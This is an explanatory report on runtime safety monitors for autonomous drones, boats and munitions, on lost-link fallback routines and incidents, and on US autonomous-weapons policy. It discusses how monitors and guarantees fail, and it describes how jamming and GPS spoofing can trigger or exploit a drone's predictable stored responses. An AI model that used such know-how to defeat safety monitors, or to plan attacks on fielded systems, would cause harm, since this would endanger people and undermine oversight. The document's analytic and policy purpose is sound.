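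Unnecessary switches are especially harmful when the backup ends the flight. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a six-rotor drone that must follow a route inside a box of approved airspace. If the drone seems about to leave the box, the backup stops the rotors and opens a parachute, and the switch cannot be reversed. The researchers set the random winds so that, without a monitor, the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights.

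The switch computes a weighted sum of nine quantities rather than using a neural network, which would be hard to verify. The quantities are the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute is already open. Training imposed a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and an adjustable penalty for opening the parachute. Raising the second penalty makes the switch less likely to open the parachute.

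The parachute complicated the training because deploying it ends the flight. Reinforcement learning normally discovers what works by trying random actions. A program that randomly deployed the parachute on just one step in 200 would complete fewer than 1% of 1,000-step flights, leaving it almost no completed missions to learn from. The researchers solved this by starting from flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

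The learned switch then consistently kept the drone in the box more often than that simple rule did for the same number of parachute openings, probably because a distance threshold treats a drone flying along the edge like one flying straight at it. However, the simulated parachute only slowed the drone's fall. A real one also drifts with the wind, perhaps out of the box, so the switch might have to act earlier than in the simulation.

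Miller and colleagues, some of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory, looked at backups that can hand control back. They wanted the high-performance controller to fly as much as possible without an accident. In their method, the program earns 1 point for every step on which that controller is in charge and a huge penalty for reaching an unsafe state:

penalty = −r ÷ (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of steps, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the values they used for most scenarios (r = 1, γ = 0.995 and n = 400), the penalty is about 1,500 points. All the rewards the program could ever earn add up to 200 at most, and even a penalty on the last step, after discounting, still cancels that. An accident can therefore never pay. The researchers prove that if the best policy under these scores has a total of zero or more,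 it is safe and also makes the most use of the high-performance controller that safety allows.

They compared the learned switch with an existing method that calculates all the states the vehicle could reach and switches if any is unsafe. The table shows the share of time each method left the high-performance controller in charge, averaged over 100 simulated runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Existing method |
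|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader in circles | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method had an accident in these runs. The existing method did better in two of the five scenarios, which the researchers attribute to imperfect training. In the single-aircraft scenario, the learned switch took under 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 180 to 190 for the existing method. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers almost 4 metres in 190 milliseconds.

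The proof applies to the best possible policy, but training produces a neural network that only approximates it. The evidence that the trained network is safe therefore comes from the test runs, and 100 runs without an accident are consistent with a true accident rate of up to about 3%. An army that has to certify the switch may prefer the drone's nine-term formula, which an engineer can read, even if a neural network would leave the AI in charge for longer.

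### An escape route that does not need the camera

Both methods assume that the monitor knows roughly where the vehicle is. If the vehicle finds its position with a camera and a neural network, one failure can disable both the AI and the position estimate the backup needs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by planning for the failure before it happens.

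At every step, their planner makes two plans. The normal plan uses the camera to pursue the task. The escape plan uses only measurements that would still be available if the camera failed, such as speed, and must end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. Both plans begin with the same move, so if the camera fails just after that move, the vehicle can follow the rest of the escape plan.

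This changes how the vehicle behaves even when nothing has failed. In one simulation, a drone must cross a busy road on which it cannot land, so its escape is to land on the near side or the far side. The drone slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a path it could follow to the far side without its camera. A comparison drone that planned its escape only after the failure came down on the road.

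The researchers also tested the method on a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, a task similar to the one Chakraborty and colleagues used. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position on the runway, and then rain, snow or darkness sets in. The escape is to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs to set the detector's threshold and 900 to test it. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented an accident.

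The method comes with a guarantee:

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − 1 ÷ (N + 1) − D.

Here δ is the miss rate the designer allows the detector, N is the number of perception failures recorded while setting the threshold, and D measures how far conditions in use differ from those in the recordings. A total risk of 10% requires at least 10 recorded failures, 1% at least 100, and 0.1% at least 1,000. D is harder to deal with in war, because the guarantee weakens as D grows and nobody can calculate it in advance for an opponent who changes tactics. The vehicle also cannot return to normal operation after an escape. A technician can reach an aircraft stopped on a runway, but probably not a drone that has landed on the enemy side of the front.

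### A safe vehicle can still fail its mission

All these monitors protect the vehicle. Tsai and Hariri (2026) point out in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* that a command can be safe for the vehicle and still ruin the mission. A car can skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or take a route that uses too much fuel without coming near a collision.

One monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe and could still finish the mission. Otherwise, a backup controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Researchers tested the monitor in a highway simulator by inserting faults into the high-level commands, with 108 runs for each method.

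Missions succeeded 44% of the time both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only vehicle safety. The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a forbidden area from 31% to 15%. When it predicted one step ahead instead of four, the success rate was 52% and the backup took over about three times as often. In fault-free runs, the four-step version rejected 8% of good commands.

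In all 30 failed runs analysed, the backup had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also failed on basic safety, often in dense traffic. Detection was late or missing in only nine runs. A better backup would therefore have helped more than a better detector. The backup used here lacked the proof of safety that the original Simplex idea requires.

For a military drone, the forbidden area could be a neighbouring country's airspace, and the fuel limit could be the charge needed to get home. These checks extend runtime assurance beyond collisions, but they still depend only on places, times and quantities.

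### Why the guarantee does not extend to targets

The switching rule needs a definition of "unsafe" that a machine can test against measurements. "Do not hit the ground" works because the aircraft can check its height above mapped terrain. "Do not attack an unlawful target" cannot be tested this way, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding animals or a soldier trying to surrender, and all three can look the same to a camera. Whether an attack is lawful can also depend on what the attacker expects to gain and how many civilians it may harm, which the machine cannot work out from positions alone.

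A second AI model can check the first model's targets. This adds some protection, but it is not runtime assurance in the strict sense, because nobody has verified the second model. The monitors that Dario and colleagues placed around a runway detector caught only about half of its errors on ordinary images, and recognising a runway is much easier than judging a person's status. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, such as misidentifying a tractor under a tarpaulin.

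Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a recent version of Simplex for AI agents that run engineering software and track objects in orbit. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated reference, such as an orbit calculation, determines the final decision. They argue that a model's confidence cannot replace that reference. Their approach works where physics supplies the reference, but no equation can distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

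The best-known attempt to extend the idea to weapon release is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in the late 2000s. It sits between the attack-planning software and the weapon, and blocks an attack unless at least one explicit rule calls for it and no rule forbids it. As in Simplex, a simple component can overrule a complex one. But the governor applies its rules to descriptions that other software provides. If the recognition model misclassifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still allow the attack.

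Before a weapon is released, a monitor can still check that the aim point lies inside an approved area, that the authorisation has not expired and that no hospital on a stored list is within the blast radius. These conditions are measurable, and a no-strike default can require all of them. The checks limit where and when a mistake can happen, but they do not identify the target, so a tractor inside the approved area can pass them all.

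The backup is also unusually simple at this stage, because the weapon only has to stay where it is. After release, the switching rule applies to the munition much as it does to the drone and the wall. If a munition dives at 60 metres a second and needs four seconds to steer to empty ground, it must turn away at least 240 metres before impact. An engineer can prove that it will turn in time once the order comes, but the proof doesn't help anyone decide whether to give the order.

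## What do drones and munitions do when the link is lost?

A drone that has lost its link cannot receive new orders, so the crew must choose its response before take-off. That response is usually a stored routine with little or no AI, which makes it fairly easy to check in advance. But the crew chooses it without knowing where the drone will be when the link fails or what will be happening there.

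### The standard sequence

Details vary between aircraft and missions, but most routines follow the same order.

| Step | Purpose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a timeout | Ignore brief dropouts | The drone can safely keep doing what it was doing |
| Climb or circle | Regain the signal | Terrain or distance blocked the radio, and the sky above is clear |
| Fly a stored route | Get closer to a working antenna, or away from a jammer | The drone's position is correct, the route is still clear and enough charge remains |
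| Land, or crash at a chosen place | End the flight where it does least harm | The place is still friendly, or still empty, and the drone can find it |

Climbing helps because the radio waves that drones use travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, with a powerful enough radio, a drone can reach an antenna near the ground at a distance of roughly

distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × √(height in metres).

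A drone's radio horizon is 41 kilometres from a height of 100 metres and 82 kilometres from 400 metres. Climbing may restore the link in seconds if a ridge blocked the signal, but it can make things worse if the cause was a jammer, because it gives the jammer and any enemy radar a clearer line to the drone.

Circling uses charge that the drone needs for its return. Suppose the drone is 12 kilometres from its recovery point and flies at 20 metres a second. The trip back takes 10 minutes in still air but 20 minutes against a headwind of 10 metres a second. With 25 minutes of charge left, the drone can circle for 15 minutes in still air but only 5 in the wind. If it were set to wait a fixed 10 minutes, it would run out of charge before it got back against the wind.

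The route home can also be unsuitable for the drone's surroundings. Topcon's manual for the Falcon 8+, a small commercial drone, lists three link-loss procedures, and the operator must choose one each time they switch the drone on. In one, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height stops, then flies home at its current height. That works over fields, but not if a taller hill or building is in the way.

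Larger drones that lose their satellite link often fly back to within range of a direct radio link from their base. Other airspace users need to know the route. US aviation researchers have suggested that air traffic controllers should receive it within two minutes, and that the aircraft should then make no turn for at least four minutes. At NASA, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues simulated routes that followed current lost-link procedures and a more cautious route through less busy airspace. A military drone also has to pass its own side's air defences, so their crews need to know the route too.

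Most of the sequence depends on navigation. Without satellite signals, a simple drone estimates its position from its compass, its airspeed and the wind. If the wind estimate is wrong by 2 metres a second, a ten-minute flight ends 1.2 kilometres from the intended point. The drone may be close enough to regain a radio link, but not to land on a runway.

The US defence company Anduril had this problem in Ukraine with an early version of Ghost, its small reconnaissance helicopter. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge who said the company had misjudged how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming early in the war and that a later model addressed them. Landing without satellite navigation has since become more practical. Naval Today's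 *US Navy drone lands autonomously on moving ship without GPS* (2026) describes how a US Navy drone landed itself on a moving ship without GPS in October 2026.

A drone launched from a ship cannot count on finding the ship at the launch point when it returns, because the ship moves. At 20 knots, a ship travels more than 18 kilometres in half an hour. It may also have sunk. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this possibility in November 2026, a month after the US Navy first sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with a carrier strike group.

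### When the routine does not start

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Navy's air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. A stored program should have brought the aircraft straight back to the airfield, according to a Navy spokesman in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, the helicopter flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

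The Fire Scout helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington, the programme manager said in Ramsay (2010), *Drone Flies Blind Near D.C*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the link was lost for about 20 minutes. The operators then switched to a second ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter safely. No other aircraft had to change course, but the military almost launched fighters and discussed shooting the Fire Scout down, a senior officer said in AP's *Errant drone near DC almost met by fighter jets* (2010).

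The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its stored procedures (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws partly on Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine and fly on. The aircraft did carry out part of its lost-link response by broadcasting the code that tells air traffic controllers about lost communications.

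Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. It can arise if the software treats any message as proof that the link is back, so that one late command cancels the routine even if no more messages follow. A safer rule would cancel the routine only after messages have passed in both directions for several seconds, and would restart it if they stopped.

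Other aircraft have failed in similar ways. In August 2017, the crew of an MQ-1B Predator on a combat support mission permanently lost the ability to monitor and control it, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. Air Force Times (2019) reported that the aircraft crashed in southeastern Turkey without starting its stored emergency mission. Over Afghanistan, a larger MQ-9 Reaper also did not follow its stored procedures, and The Register reports that a US fighter shot it down before it crossed the border.

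Sometimes nobody can tell whether the lost-link routine ran. A Predator that disappeared over Afghanistan in July 2011 was already flying on its backup navigation system when the link dropped. US Air Force investigators found no wreckage and could not determine the cause.

### A response the enemy can predict

A lost-link routine that works as designed can still help an opponent who knows what it does. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone. It had landed mainly intact, a few hundred miles from its home runway at Kandahar, Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden*.

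The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports an unnamed engineer's claim that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications and then falsified its GPS position, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation placed it at its home base. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* quotes the engineer as saying that noise on the communications "force[s] the bird into autopilot". On this account, the Iranians used jamming to trigger the drone's stored routine at a time of their choosing and spoofing to control where it landed.

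A senior US official told Fox News the claim was "ludicrous". *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reports that some GPS specialists considered the method technically possible but were not convinced. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not include an automatic landing at its home base.

The distance to Kandahar is another reason for doubt. At touchdown, the false position would have had to differ from the true one by that whole distance. If it was 300 miles, a spoofer would have needed about 111 days to move the position at 5 centimetres a second, which is slow enough to escape many monitors. The attack would therefore have required a large jump or a very fast drift, which a comparison with the motion sensors should expose. Military receivers can also use encrypted signals that are hard to imitate.

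The claim could still be true despite these objections. Some navigation software, such as ArduPilot's, eventually accepts a satellite position that disagrees with its own estimate, and the RQ-170's software is secret. But the full story is true only if several safeguards were absent or failed together. The first half, the jamming, is much easier to believe, because jamming a link takes far less skill than faking a position, and an opponent can trigger a drone's fixed response to jamming at will.

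A predictable return can also lead the enemy to the battery's crew. The crew can reduce this risk by placing the recovery point away from themselves and changing it between flights. They can also require a short-range coded signal at the landing site, so that the drone does not land based on its navigation alone. However, their own air defences need to know the route, and frequent changes increase the chance that someone is using an outdated version.

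### Making a weapon harmless

An armed drone's stored routine must also specify what happens to its weapon. The law limits when a weapon may attack without a link, but engineers need ways to prevent an unwanted explosion regardless of what the law allows.

Prevention begins with the fuze, the device that sets off the explosive. US military standards require at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition, such as the acceleration of launch and the airflow of flight. If a munition falls off a truck, the shock may release one but not the other. If each feature fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If a fault in shared software also releases both once in 100,000 times, the total risk is 11 times as high.

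Operators' commands need similar separation. A 2011 Pentagon test report found that pressing the space bar could start the Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence, according to HeliHub (2011). Christian Fighter Pilot, a website on military flying, reports that an operator had pressed the key by accident with a headset wire, though it calls some of the headlines sensationalist. An ordinary typing key is a poor choice even for the first step of such a sequence. Pentagon testers also found that deleting a target from the operator's list during flight could cut the link, so a drone can enter its lost-link routine without any jamming.

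An order to attack can carry an expiry time and a boundary, which the weapon checks before it finally arms. The time check needs no link, because even a cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day. The boundary check is weaker because a spoofer can falsify the weapon's position reading. The US Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft that regains its link with weapons energised and an old order to fire. An expiry time would help here by making the old order invalid.

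The time limit is a compromise. In two minutes, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre, and civilians may enter the area. A ten-second limit leaves less time for such changes, but it also lets a short burst of jamming cancel the attack.

A wave-off is an order to break off an attack that has already begun. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, accept wave-offs, such as the American Switchblade. In the previous section's example, a munition diving at 60 metres a second had to turn at least 240 metres before impact, so the order has to arrive by then. If the video, the operator's reaction and the returning command take another three seconds in total, the last picture the operator can act on is taken 420 metres before impact.

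The link is more likely to fail as the munition loses height, so designers have to decide what the munition does if it loses contact during the dive. It can continue unless the operator calls off the attack, as munitions with terminal guidance do in Ukraine, but jamming then blocks the operator's order. The alternative is to break off unless it keeps receiving permission, which lets the defender protect the target by jamming the link.

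A loitering munition that finds no target can destroy itself in the air, but this scatters fragments over anyone below. The self-destruct mechanism may also fail. If it fails once in every 50 attempts, 1,000 attempts would leave about 20 unexploded warheads on the ground.

Diving into an empty area avoids some of this, but the munition has to find the area. With the 1.2-kilometre wind error, the ground must be clear for at least that distance in every direction. It must also still be empty when the munition arrives, since a field that was empty in the morning's images may hold a refugee camp by evening. Bringing the munition back saves an expensive weapon, but only if its fuze can reliably return to a safe state before people approach it.

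### Stopping at sea

Stopping seems a better fallback for a boat than for an aircraft, because a boat can float with its engine idle. US Navy trials in 2025 showed that stopping has limits for boats too.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and "automatically idled", according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says more than a dozen were affected. The idled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

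In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed, and argued that such exercises are the right place to find problems.

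Idling is a reasonable fail-safe response for one boat in open water, but here the failure stopped many boats in the same place at once, and each needed a tow. Even a current of one knot would carry an idle boat more than 18 kilometres in ten hours. Holding position would be safer, but it depends on navigation and control software, which may have failed.

A drone boat that stops can also become an obstacle to other boats. During a separate test off California in July, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. Video of the collision shows the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Stopping could be a safe fallback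 for the first boat only if the second detected it and steered away.

Human crews may also fail to notice a small, low vessel. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that, after a US government research drone and a pleasure boat collided, investigators found the drone had been hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring. Lights, a radar reflector and a radio beacon with its own battery would make a disabled boat easier to detect, although a navy may not want them on in wartime.

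The most dangerous of the 2025 incidents happened in June, while support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with the boats' autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that released the safety lock on its autonomy mode, and the boat started moving, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects.

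This rule suits open water, but the drone boat was still tied to its towboat. It sped away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. The drone then turned back towards the towboat for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third towboat rescued the man in the water. The capsized towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. The drone boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

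The Navy has since armed boats of this type. In the RIMPAC 2026 exercise, it used one as a one-way attack drone against a decommissioned warship, according to Sandboxx (2026). The boats can carry up to 1,000 pounds. If an armed boat idles after a fault, its warhead must also return to a safe state before anyone comes alongside to tow it.

### The newest combat aircraft

The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed fighters meant to work with crewed ones, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Public accounts of the tests reveal little about what either aircraft does after losing its link. SpaceWar reported that the YFQ-42A flew a four-hour mission in autonomy mode under a single operator on the ground, which shows how few people can control the aircraft while the link works. The YFQ-42A's crash in April 2026 doesn't reveal its lost-link behavior either, because an autopilot error caused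 the crash. *GA-ASI & US Air Force Return YFQ-42A CCA to Flight Testing* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the aircraft was flying again by late May after safety reviews and software changes. The Air Force has a good reason to keep the stored lost-link response secret, because an enemy who knew it could prepare for it.

More is public about how the software fits together. The Air Force owns a common design that lets one company's mission software run on another company's aircraft. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says RTX Collins supplies the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A. This design makes the software easier to replace, but someone has to decide which program starts the lost-link routine and which can cancel it. The Navy's boats also combined products from different companies. A person with direct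 knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents involved human error and communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

If the lost-link routine is part of the mission software, a crash of that software disables the fallback too. Putting the routine in the flight-control software avoids this, but that software may have no information about the mission, so it could turn the aircraft for home while a crewed fighter is flying close beside it.

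## What do the rules require of a weapon that loses contact?

Engineers can build a weapon to return home, hold fire or continue its attack when the link fails. For the US armed forces, the main rules on this are in Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons that binds the department but is not a law. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it in 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026. Only the 2012 version had a rule specifically for lost communications.

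### The 2012 rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied that rule to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications are degraded or lost, such a weapon must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator has not already selected.

A weapon can comply with this rule without a link, because it needs only a stored record of the selected targets and an instruction not to add to it. The rule also took effect as soon as communications degraded, so a weapon with a patchy connection could not select new targets on its own either.

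However, the rule restricted only the choice of new targets. If an operator marked a tank on a screen and jamming cut the link four seconds later, the rule still allowed the weapon to dive at the tank, because the operator had already selected it. Munitions with terminal guidance depend on this permission.

The rule also did not cover autonomous weapons, which can select targets themselves. Apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems, these weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The lost-communications rule did not stop an approved autonomous weapon from selecting new targets after its link failed.

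Even a semi-autonomous weapon that broke the rule arguably faced a harder approval process rather than a ban. The rule appeared in a list of weapons that could skip senior approval, and developers of a weapon outside the list could still apply to the three officials for approval.

### What the 2023 text changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the rule. It still lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of failure, but this does not replace the rule, because the 2012 definition of failure already included communications degradation, as quoted at the time by FAS, an American science policy group.

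Much of the old rule survives indirectly. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review even if an operator selects its targets on every normal flight. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes this wording as new. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his notes on the most significant changes do not mention the deleted rule.

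Dropping the 2012 rule still removed a protection, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its designers intend. If tracking software loses the marked tank in smoke and locks on to a similar vehicle beside it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, since nobody intended it to select a new target. The 2012 rule gave engineers a specific behaviour to prevent when the link failed, whereas the 2023 text leaves such errors to a general duty to minimise failures.

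Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Designers may choose a no-strike default, but US policy does not require one for every weapon.

The 2023 text also defines a "specific target group", which an operator can select as a whole. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive. If its link fails, a weapon sent against a particular column can still choose a vehicle within it and remain semi-autonomous. A weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

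Neither version sets an expiry time for an operator's selection. Both leave that to the time limits that commanders set for each attack. Under the 2023 text, some munitions that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Delay makes this harder. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 1 kilometre of its last known position after two minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres, which is 25 times as large and far more likely to contain other vehicles, such as a farmer's tractor.

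### The duty to stop or ask

Both versions contain a separate rule that may require a weapon to stop its attack after it loses contact. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the attack or seek more operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other relevant conditions.

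This duty applies when the weapon cannot complete the attack as intended, so a lost link alone does not trigger it. If this happens after the link is lost, the weapon cannot receive new instructions, and the only lawful choice left under the policy is to stop. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a tank within ten minutes and inside a box 2 kilometres across, and jamming cuts the link after three minutes. The table shows how the 2023 text applies to this and similar cases.

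| Situation after the link fails | What the 2023 text implies |
|---|---|
| The selected tank is still in the box after six minutes | The attack may go ahead |
| The operator selected a particular column, and the weapon has to choose a vehicle in it | The attack may go ahead |
| The selected tank has left the box | The weapon must end the attack |
| The ten minutes have run out | The weapon must end the attack |
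| The weapon finds a different, more valuable target | A semi-autonomous weapon may not attack it; an autonomous one may, if the new target fits its approval and the commander's intentions |

Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A commander could approve an area 100 kilometres across for a whole day, and a weapon that lost contact in the first minute could stay within those limits while the situation there changed completely.

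The duty is also only as reliable as the weapon's ability to check its limits, and spoofing can hide the fact that it has left its permitted area. Scharre notes another weakening in the 2023 text, which requires testing, training and procedures to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as described, whereas the 2012 text required them to "ensure" this.

### Weapons that depend on remote supervision

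The 2023 directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. These include weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version exempted a narrower group of defensive weapons, used in places with people present. Scharre points out that those people could have shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The 2023 version allows the supervisor to be somewhere else.

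US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications. Together, the two definitions imply that operators must still be able to stop an attack after the weapon loses its link.

A remote gun that keeps firing after its only link fails therefore seems not to qualify as operator-supervised, so it would need senior review, though the directive does not state this explicitly. A developer might argue that a second link or a short time limit on firing is enough. The second link would have to use a different path, because one jammer could otherwise cut both.

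### Exemptions and waivers

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. Unless officials treat the battery's reconnaissance drone and guns as one weapon system, the drone is exempt, even though the guns fire at the positions it reports. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. This might exempt a basic attack drone flown by video, but adding software that can select targets would bring the drone under the directive.

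In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text required the three approving officials to request the waiver together, while the 2023 text lets any one of four officials request it. The waiver does not remove the general duty to stop or ask, which appears in a separate part of the directive. A weapon whose review was waived should still end an attack that it cannot complete as intended, but the senior officials need not have verified that it will.

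A law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. They suggest also requiring a notice when the department extends a waiver, since a temporary exception could otherwise continue for years.

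### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that, but it contains no rule for lost communications.

The memorandum includes robustness and controllability among its general aims without ranking them, but the two can conflict when a link fails. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Jamming prevents an operator from monitoring a distant drone, so a weapon that keeps fighting may be robust but no longer controllable.

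Another provision requires the government to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. They also may not materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* explains that a vendor could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The article links the provision to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted as a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

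The provision has a practical use for edge AI. If a field computer has to contact its vendor's licence server every day, its software may stop working after a day of jamming. Removing that dependence makes the computer more reliable without giving a weapon any new authority to attack.

The mention of adversaries is harder to interpret, but the provision is best read as targeting hidden access, remote shut-off switches and unapproved updates. The department could then still design its own cautious fallbacks, or accept a vendor's fallback that it understands and has approved. A literal reading could count against any fallback that an enemy can trigger, since an enemy could disable a weapon that holds fire when jammed, but no contract can stop an enemy from transmitting radio noise.

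The short deadline drew objections. In a letter, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from firing on US troops. He also warned that adversaries might cause incidents by manipulating systems that the US had fielded too quickly. A predictable response to lost communications would be an obvious target for such manipulation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

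NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and the 90th day after the signing was 3 September 2026. No new directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The department may have completed a revision without releasing it. It must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, as Basumallik and colleagues note, but the briefing need not be public, and the memorandum also provided for a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little even about how it applies the current policy. It is therefore unknown whether the lost-communications rule will return.

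### The bills in Congress

Congress could put such a rule into law, and a defence secretary could not then remove it by rewriting a directive. In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The House and Senate armed services committees also wrote provisions on autonomous weapons into their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

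| Proposal | What it would require | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| HALO Act, S. 4697 | Weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets when communications degrade or fail | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 June |
| Kelly's bill, S. 4682 | Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control when a system is degraded, jammed or spoofed, with qualifications | Referred to the same committee on 4 June |
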